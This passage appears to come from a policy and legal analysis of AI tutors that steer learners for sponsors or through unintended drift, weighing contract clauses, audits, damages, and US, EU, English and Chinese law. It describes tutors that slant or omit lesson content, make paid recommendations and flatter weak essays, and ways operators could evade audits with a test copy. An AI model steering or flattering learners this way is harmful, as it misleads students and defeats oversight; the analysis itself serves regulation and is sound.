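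Few contracts allow such sums. The California State agreement caps most claims at what the university paid in the previous 12 months. LAist reports that the university paid about $15 million for the year to June 2026, and according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI*, the new contract costs $13 million a year. Under that cap, OpenAI's largest university customer could not have recovered the full $20 million in this example. The cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which would probably include a secret deal with a sponsor, but it probably would apply to drift, because nobody intended it.

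A university would also struggle to show what a slanted lesson had cost it. A contract can avoid that argument by fixing the sum in advance, but courts in many countries refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. It is safer to tie the sum to real costs, such as a refund of fees, a new audit and the teaching of the missing material. If 100 districts could each claim $200,000, the supplier would still risk $20 million. New Hampshire's form also lets the state suspend payment during a breach and never pay the money for that period. This is easier for a school than recovering money from the supplier, because the supplier has to make the claim.

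Audits can replace much of this. Suppose an auditor tests one of 40 sensitive topics each year, chosen at random, and would have an 80% chance of detecting the drinks company's omission if it tested that topic. This raises the yearly chance of discovery by two percentage points, to almost 4%. The operator's expected loss is then about $1.2 million, which is more than the sponsor's offer even without damages. But if the audit were confidential, other customers might never hear of the omission, and most of the $30 million loss would disappear.

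Damages can replace audits less easily when the supplier is small. Whatever damages the contract sets, deterring the $5 million start-up from the earlier example requires a chance of discovery above 20%, so the auditor would need to test about ten of the 40 topics every year. No amount of damages deters steering that nobody can detect, which may happen when the slant comes from training. A buyer should spend first on audits it can publish, then use damages to supply the deterrence that audits don't. Damages that don't depend on intent also give the supplier a reason to check its own product for drift.

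### Buyers who can't get these terms, or don't want them

A single school has little chance of changing a large company's contract, but joining other buyers helps. The standard privacy agreement already lets a supplier offer all other districts the terms it gave one. Districts can also share audits. The Future of Privacy Forum objected in *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches* that an early version of the agreement might let many districts audit one company at once. One auditor acting for all of them would meet that objection, and 500 districts could fund a $200,000 audit for $400 each.

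Large buyers can sometimes refuse to change their terms for one supplier. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* offered up to eight suppliers identical contracts to help develop tutors for English schools. Kenney (2026) reports in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* that Google won one of them, worth £360,000, but was no longer on the list of suppliers a few weeks later. The government declined to discuss the negotiations but said it would be wrong to give one supplier better terms. It had another company ready to take Google's place, whereas few schools would have a replacement ready.

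Learners who use a tutor on their own accept whatever terms the company publishes, so they depend on the law for protection. Students at a university with a good contract may not be much better off. The California State agreement gives rights only to the university and OpenAI, so a student who found steering could complain but couldn't enforce the contract. A buyer can improve on this by promising to investigate students' complaints and publish the outcome.

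None of these clauses helps when the buyer wants the steering. A ministry that asks for a flattering history course won't sue the supplier for providing one. The teachers in the study by Riahi and colleagues had good reasons for writing their aims into the system prompt, but an official could use the same prompt to remove a massacre from a history lesson. The contract should therefore require the buyer's instructions to be recorded in the same dated history as the supplier's, and open that history to outside researchers. New Hampshire's contracts become public when the department submits them for approval, which would at least let a parent or journalist see who had the right to edit the lessons. A government determined to hide its instructions would leave such terms out.

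## Choosing and applying legal rules

Most of the laws that could help a student using a free chatbot at home deal with advertising, children's data or harmful design, and few lawmakers had teaching in mind when they wrote them. Three hypothetical cases show how far these laws apply.

A 15-year-old asks a chatbot how to revise for a biology exam, and it tells her to use a study app whose maker pays the chatbot's operator. An oil company pays a tutoring firm to offer schools a climate unit that contains no false statements but emphasises natural climate change and plays down current warming. An adult on a free plan asks an AI tutor for a lesson on borrowing money, and every worked example favours a lender that sponsors the tutor.

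### American law on deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business that misleads reasonable consumers, through a false claim or an omission, about something likely to affect their choices. When a business addresses a particular group, such as teenagers, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, so the law can apply when an AI tutor gradually comes to steer learners without anyone planning it, as well as when a company makes a secret deal to steer them.

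The closest precedent is the case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU told visitors that advertisers' payments did not affect its information, while giving higher rankings and ratings to companies that paid. It also alleged that LendEDU posted fake positive reviews of itself. LendEDU settled in 2020, so no court tested the allegations. The final order forbids it to misrepresent how objective its rankings are, how payment affects any of its content, or what connections it has with the companies it covers. LendEDU also had to pay $350,000.

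The FTC didn't need to show that any of the loans were bad, because the alleged deception concerned the website's independence. The money lesson is nearly the same case, with a lesson in place of a ranking. If the operator has published a separation rule but the lender's money shaped the examples, the rule is the false statement. The same applies to the study app.

The climate unit is harder, because deception law protects people's choices as consumers and a pupil's opinion about warming isn't a purchase. But the tutor is a product, and if the firm promised schools when selling it that sponsors have no say in the lessons, it misled them about what they were buying. A written separation rule can therefore let the FTC act against the steering of beliefs. A firm that promises nothing is legally safer, which is a good reason for lawmakers to require a separation rule rather than wait for companies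 to adopt one.

The FTC mostly lacks authority over genuine non-profits, so it probably couldn't bring such a case against Khan Academy, though a state attorney general who supervises charities might. The agency also usually can't fine a business for a first breach of the general ban on deception. A payment the size of LendEDU's would hardly change an operator's calculation. In the drinks company example, adding $350,000 to a $30 million loss lowers the break-even chance of discovery from 3.33% to 3.29%.

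The FTC's power to demand documents may be more useful than its power to punish. It can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. According to Inside Privacy's *End of Year 2025 State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy*, it used this power in 2025 for an inquiry into companion chatbots. With a similar order, the FTC could ask AI tutor companies for sponsors' contracts, dated system prompts and the results of revenue experiments, which outside auditors can rarely get.

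The money lesson may also break consumer finance law. The law bars companies that offer financial products or certain related services from taking unreasonable advantage of a customer who reasonably relies on them to act in the customer's interest. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that comparison websites could break this rule by steering people towards firms that paid the sites. The bureau withdrew the warning in 2025, but the statute remains in force.

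### Privacy laws for children and pupils

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the basis of the Edmodo case, requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The student with the study app is 15, so COPPA doesn't cover her. Even if she were 12, an operator could recommend the app to everyone who asked about revision without using any child's data.

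The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) controls how schools that receive federal money share pupils' records. The harshest penalty for a school is losing that funding, and families can't sue under the act. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) applies directly to companies that design and market services for schools. These companies may not sell pupils' information, use it to target advertisements, or use it to build profiles for purposes unrelated to school. A general chatbot that a pupil chooses for herself usually falls outside both laws.

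Several states that copied California's law added a more promising clause, which lets a school service use pupils' information to recommend further educational content, provided that no third party's payment determined the recommendation. "Content" is broader than "product", so a tutor might breach the clause if an oil company paid it to recommend the company's climate unit to particular pupils. But these are still data laws, so the clause would not stop the tutor from giving every pupil the same unit, because that uses no pupil's information.

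### The Youth AI Privacy Act

The most relevant federal bill is the *Youth AI Privacy Act*, which Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced in March 2026. Section 5(a) of the substitute text applies to anyone who develops a chatbot or makes one available and who knows that a user is under 18. It bars them from setting up or altering the chatbot to advertise to that user. It also bars them from having the chatbot promote or recommend a product or service if the weight or credibility of the recommendation is "materially affected by a financial connection" with the seller.

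This wording covers the study app if the operator knows the student's age. An auditor would still want to know what "materially affected" means. In the FTC's endorsement guides, almost the same phrase refers to whether customers would take a recommendation less seriously if they knew about the payment. On that reading, the contract and the recommendation are enough to show a breach, even if the tutor would have named the app anyway. The phrase could also mean that the payment must have changed the recommendation, in which case a regulator would need something like a paired test. Courts would probably prefer the reading they know from the guides. It is also better for learners, because it doesn't require access to the system prompt.

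The climate unit appears to fall outside the bill. It recommends no product or service, and the oil company isn't selling anything to the pupils. The bill doesn't define "advertise", so a regulator could argue that a paid-for lesson is itself an advertisement. That would be a bold argument, since the findings at the start of the bill describe advertising as steering users towards products. Omissions also fall outside the bill, because a tutor that leaves soft drinks out of a lesson on sugar hasn't promoted anything. The money lesson isn't covered because the learner is an adult.

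#### What counts as knowing a user's age

An operator "knows" a user is a minor if it has actual knowledge or if the circumstances fairly imply it. Under Section 10, regulators are to consider whether a reasonable and prudent person would have known. The transcripts from the Common Sense Media test would be strong evidence of knowledge, because ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that users of adult accounts were 13. There would be almost no such evidence if someone who hadn't logged in asked a single question about revision.

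The digital rights group EFF objects that rules only for minors require companies to collect more data (Daly, 2026, *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*). Section 10 partly answers this objection, since the bill doesn't require companies to check ages or gather age information they don't already collect. A cautious company might do so anyway to avoid penalties. Applying the ban on paid recommendations to users of every age would remove that pressure and also protect the adult in the money lesson.

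#### Other parts of the bill that affect steering

By default, the bill would let a tutor use a minor's personal data only from the current session, which ends 12 hours after the user's last message or three days after it began, whichever comes first. A parent could extend the session to at most 30 days. This would stop a sponsor's note in the tutor's memory from influencing a year of biology lessons. It would also weaken teaching, because the tutor couldn't use a student's mistakes with fractions in September to plan a lesson in November.

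Companies also couldn't train models on minors' personal data, except to find and reduce risks of harm. That would remove one cause of drift. Another section protects employees who report violations. This raises p in the rule B > p × L for steering through training, which outsiders can hardly detect.

Section 9 treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, which can bring civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It also lets state attorneys general sue. Markey's substitute lets parents sue too, but EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed this right and weakened other provisions. Section 5(a) may also differ in the approved bill, so its wording is worth checking against the committee's final text.

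#### Where the bill stands

The bill is not law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Markey (2026), and FastDemocracy's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) listed no later action at the end of that month. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House had already passed its own online safety package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators call essential.

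In mid-November some senators hoped to pass online safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes only one as already included, a measure on child sexual exploitation. There is no sign that Markey's bill has been added. If Markey's bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (2026), introduced in June, faces the same deadline. It combines a ban on advertising targeted at children with independent audits.

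### State laws on chatbots

States have moved faster. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Few deal with paid influence. Utah's law does, requiring a chatbot to identify an advertisement and disclose the sponsor, but it covers only mental health chatbots.

California's governor signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses the bill's late-June version, which requires operators to prevent product advertisements during chats with children and bars them from using a child's data to target advertising. OpenAI says it currently shows no ads to teenagers, so it gave up little by supporting these rules.

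The June version also forbids "excessively sycophantic" answers, meaning those that validate what a user wants in order to increase engagement, to a degree likely to undermine the user's own judgement. This is the only rule here that comes close to covering the tutor that praises weak essays to win renewals.

SB 1119 covers the study app only if its chatbot is a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT may well fit that description, but a tutor that only marks algebra probably doesn't. The climate unit isn't a product advertisement, so this law doesn't cover it either.

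The penalties in the June version were far larger than LendEDU's payment, at up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 per child for an intentional one. An operator that knowingly let the paid recommendation reach 2,000 children could owe $30 million, which would double its loss from discovery in the drinks company example. The penalties for negligence can also apply to drift. These figures predate the final amendments, so operators should rely on the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces as chapter 190.

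California's auditors would report confidentially to the attorney general. South Carolina's design code for children's services requires annual audits by independent third parties, and the state posts the reports publicly, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (2026). Parents and schools can act on a public report, so South Carolina's approach is the better model for regulating steering. But both states' audits are about children's safety, and an auditor could complete one without asking who paid for a lesson.

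### Europe and China

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

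An unnecessary subscription to a study app is unlikely to cause significant harm. The money lesson might, if it led someone already in financial difficulty into ruinous debt. For the climate unit, a regulator would have to identify a decision that each pupil made differently because of the unit and show that the decision caused significant harm, which seems close to impossible.

The act also treats some educational AI as high-risk, including systems that evaluate what pupils have learned and use the result to guide what they study next. Many adaptive tutors do this. Their providers will have to keep logs, document how the system works and examine their data for bias. Those records would help someone investigate steering, although the act doesn't require providers to list their sponsors. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December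 2027.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes nearest to covering the climate unit. Its definition of an advertisement fits the unit, because it includes information that promotes someone's message for payment, whether or not the purpose is commercial. An online platform has to label such a message and say who paid for it, and it may not use profiling to choose advertisements for users it knows are minors. But the act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, and a tutor that answers one pupil at a time probably isn't one. Small companies are also exempt from these duties. For the study app and the money lesson, EU consumer law works better, because it bans hidden advertising and misleading omissions by any trader.

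In England, the product safety standards described in the section on contracts are only guidance, but they cover the study app if the student uses the chatbot through her school. An older law, the Education Act 1996, is relevant to the climate unit. It forbids state-maintained schools to promote partisan political views and requires balanced treatment of political issues. In 2007 a school governor used it to challenge the government's distribution of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* to schools. The judge accepted the film's main scientific claims and allowed schools to show it, but only with guidance notes that pointed out where it departed from mainstream science.

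A parent could use the same law against the oil company's unit, but the company's supporters could use it to demand more space for their side. The result would depend on which parts of climate change a court treated as science and which as politics. The duty applies to schools, not tutor companies, and doesn't help a pupil who studies alone.

China regulates content directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public, which would include a tutor, to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were to test a model with at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The method resembles the audits described earlier, but its purpose is to make sure that tutors favor the views the government wants.

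The table shows how each rule would probably apply to the three cases.

| Rule | Study app, aged 15 | Climate unit | Money lesson, adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC law on deception | Yes, if the operator hides the payment or claims to be independent | Only if the firm promised schools that sponsors have no say | Yes |
| COPPA | No, she is over 12 | No | No |
| FERPA and SOPIPA | Only if the tutor misuses school data | No | No |
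| Youth AI Privacy Act (not yet law) | Yes, if the operator knows her age | Apparently not | No |
| California's SB 1119 | Yes, if the tutor is a companion chatbot | No | No |
| EU ban on manipulation | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Only if serious harm is likely |
| EU Digital Services Act | Label required, if the tutor is an online platform | Label required, on the same condition | Label required, on the same condition |
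| English school standards and education law | Yes in school, but as guidance | Possibly, through the duty of balance | No, though consumer law may apply |

### Comparing the instruments

Lawmakers could choose from six instruments to fill these gaps. In the table, "duty of loyalty" means a legal duty to put the learner's interests ahead of the operator's, as lawyers must do for their clients.

| Instrument | What it catches | Cost in free access | How companies could evade it |
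|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising ban | Ads and, if the wording covers them, paid recommendations | The highest, since the operator loses all its advertising income | The sponsor gives a donation or free lessons instead |
| Cap on advertising | Heavy dependence on advertisers, but no particular slanted lesson | Moderate | The operator sells fewer, dearer ads or moves to referral fees |
| Separation rule | Paid changes to products and beliefs alike, if it covers training, retrieval and the owner's interests | Low, since the operator can still sell labelled ads | Ad and tutor teams stay apart on paper, while product tests still reward revenue |
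| Disclosure | Hidden payers | Very low | Faint labels, long lists and gifts through intermediaries |
| Duty of loyalty | Omissions, flattery and the owner's own interests | Uncertain, since fear of lawsuits may close small free tutors | The operator defines the learner's interests so loosely that anything fits |
| Mandatory audit | Measurable slant on the tested topics, including drift | Low for large tutors and high for small ones | A friendly auditor, or a test copy that differs from the real tutor |

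The cost of an ad ban depends on when it starts and whom it covers. In August 2026, OpenAI could have given up its roughly $1 a year in ad revenue per weekly user without closing its free plan. Giving up the $36 per user it hopes for in 2030 would be much harder. Now is a good time to ban ads to minors, because OpenAI shows them none and would lose almost nothing. For adults, the model by Ji and colleagues suggests that a cap may serve free users better than a ban.

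A disclosure law would cover the climate unit, which a ban or a cap would not, if it applied to lessons as well as advertisements. American broadcasting law offers a model. Broadcasters must name anyone who pays for a programme. When a programme discusses a controversial public issue, they must also name anyone who supplied scripts or other material to get it on air, even without payment. In 2000 the Federal Communications Commission told television networks that they should have named the government as a sponsor of programmes that counted towards its anti-drug advertising deals. A similar rule for tutors would cover free worksheets from an oil company.

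Disclosure alone is weak protection, since a chatbot kept much of its influence even when a notice revealed its instructions. Naming the payer is more useful to teachers, journalists and auditors, who then know which lessons to test.

A duty of loyalty would in principle cover all three cases. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued for a similar duty on companies that hold people's data. Law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that the duty may leave a harmful business model intact. In tutoring, it is also hard to define a learner's interests. A court could easily decide that an expensive loan was bad for a borrower, but it would find it much harder to decide how many minutes a climate unit should spend on natural variation to serve a 14-year-old's interests. The duty therefore suits lessons about money or health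 better than lessons about history or civics.

Industry groups already object to the cost of audits. The California committee reports that the American Innovators Network opposed SB 1119, arguing that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. If an audit costs $200,000 a year, it adds 2 cents per learner for a tutor with ten million learners and $20 for one with ten thousand. Lawmakers could exempt tutors below a certain size, or have one auditor test many small tutors that run on the same model.

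The strongest combination is probably a ban on ads and paid recommendations to minors, a separation rule and sponsor disclosure for everyone, and public audits of the larger tutors. The separation rule depends on audits to catch breaches, and without the rule, an auditor who found that a sponsor had changed a lesson would have no violation to report. A tutor labelled as an oil company's would still be legal, and a school could still choose it.

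### The free speech objection

EFF's McKinney (2026), in *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, calls the Youth AI Privacy Act and three other bills "censorious". That criticism is fairly weak when applied to section 5(a). American courts give advertising less protection than other speech, and give misleading advertising none, so a ban on hidden paid recommendations to children has a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. A total ban on labelled ads would be harder to defend, because the advertised product may be legal and the claims true.

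The objection is much stronger for the climate unit, which expresses a view on a public issue. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. In 2024 it wrote that a state may not interfere with private speakers to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. A law dictating how much of a climate lesson tutors must spend on current warming would very likely fail. How courts will treat a model's answers is less clear. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

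Regulators could target the cause of a slant rather than the slant itself. A separation rule would require only that a sponsor's payment not change the tutor's account of the climate, and a paired test can check this without anyone deciding which version is right. An operator that sincerely plays down warming could continue to do so. Disclosure rules have a similar advantage, since courts are fairly tolerant of duties to state plain facts, such as who paid. A public school can also reject a sponsored unit without censoring anyone, because choosing what to teach is its job.

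Courts protect a newspaper's freedom to soften an article to please its owner, and a tutor's owner will claim the same freedom. The separation rule is easiest to defend when the operator has told learners or schools that its lessons are independent, because the law then only requires the company to keep its promise. The rule would probably be unconstitutional in the United States if applied to an owner who openly publishes a partisan tutor, and labelling may be the most a legislature can require in that case.

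#### When the state does the steering

If officials have the power to police slanted content, they can use it for their own ends. From 1949 to 1987, the fairness doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air opposing views. People working with the Kennedy administration used it to press complaints against hostile right-wing radio stations. The Federal Communications Commission abandoned the doctrine after concluding that it made broadcasters avoid controversy altogether. A tutor company that feared similar complaints might make its climate lessons so vague that pupils learned nothing from them.

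Governments can also shape models through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. Supporters could argue that a government may set terms for its own purchases, but companies prefer to maintain one model for all their customers, so those terms could also affect what a school's tutor teaches.

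A ministry that buys a tutor can edit its system prompt without passing any law, so the state can influence tutors even if they are unregulated. A good statute would therefore count public bodies as sponsors and make them disclose their instructions as other sponsors must. It would also limit the regulator's discretion, because officials who choose which tutors to investigate can pick the companies whose politics they dislike. Selecting tutors and topics at random, and publishing the questions and answers after each audit, would make that harder to do and easier to spot.

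Even these safeguards fail if the government controls the regulator and wants the slant. Outsiders then have to do the testing. Lawmakers could protect these testers from terms of service that forbid automated use, provided that the testers leave real learners' data alone and don't overload the service.
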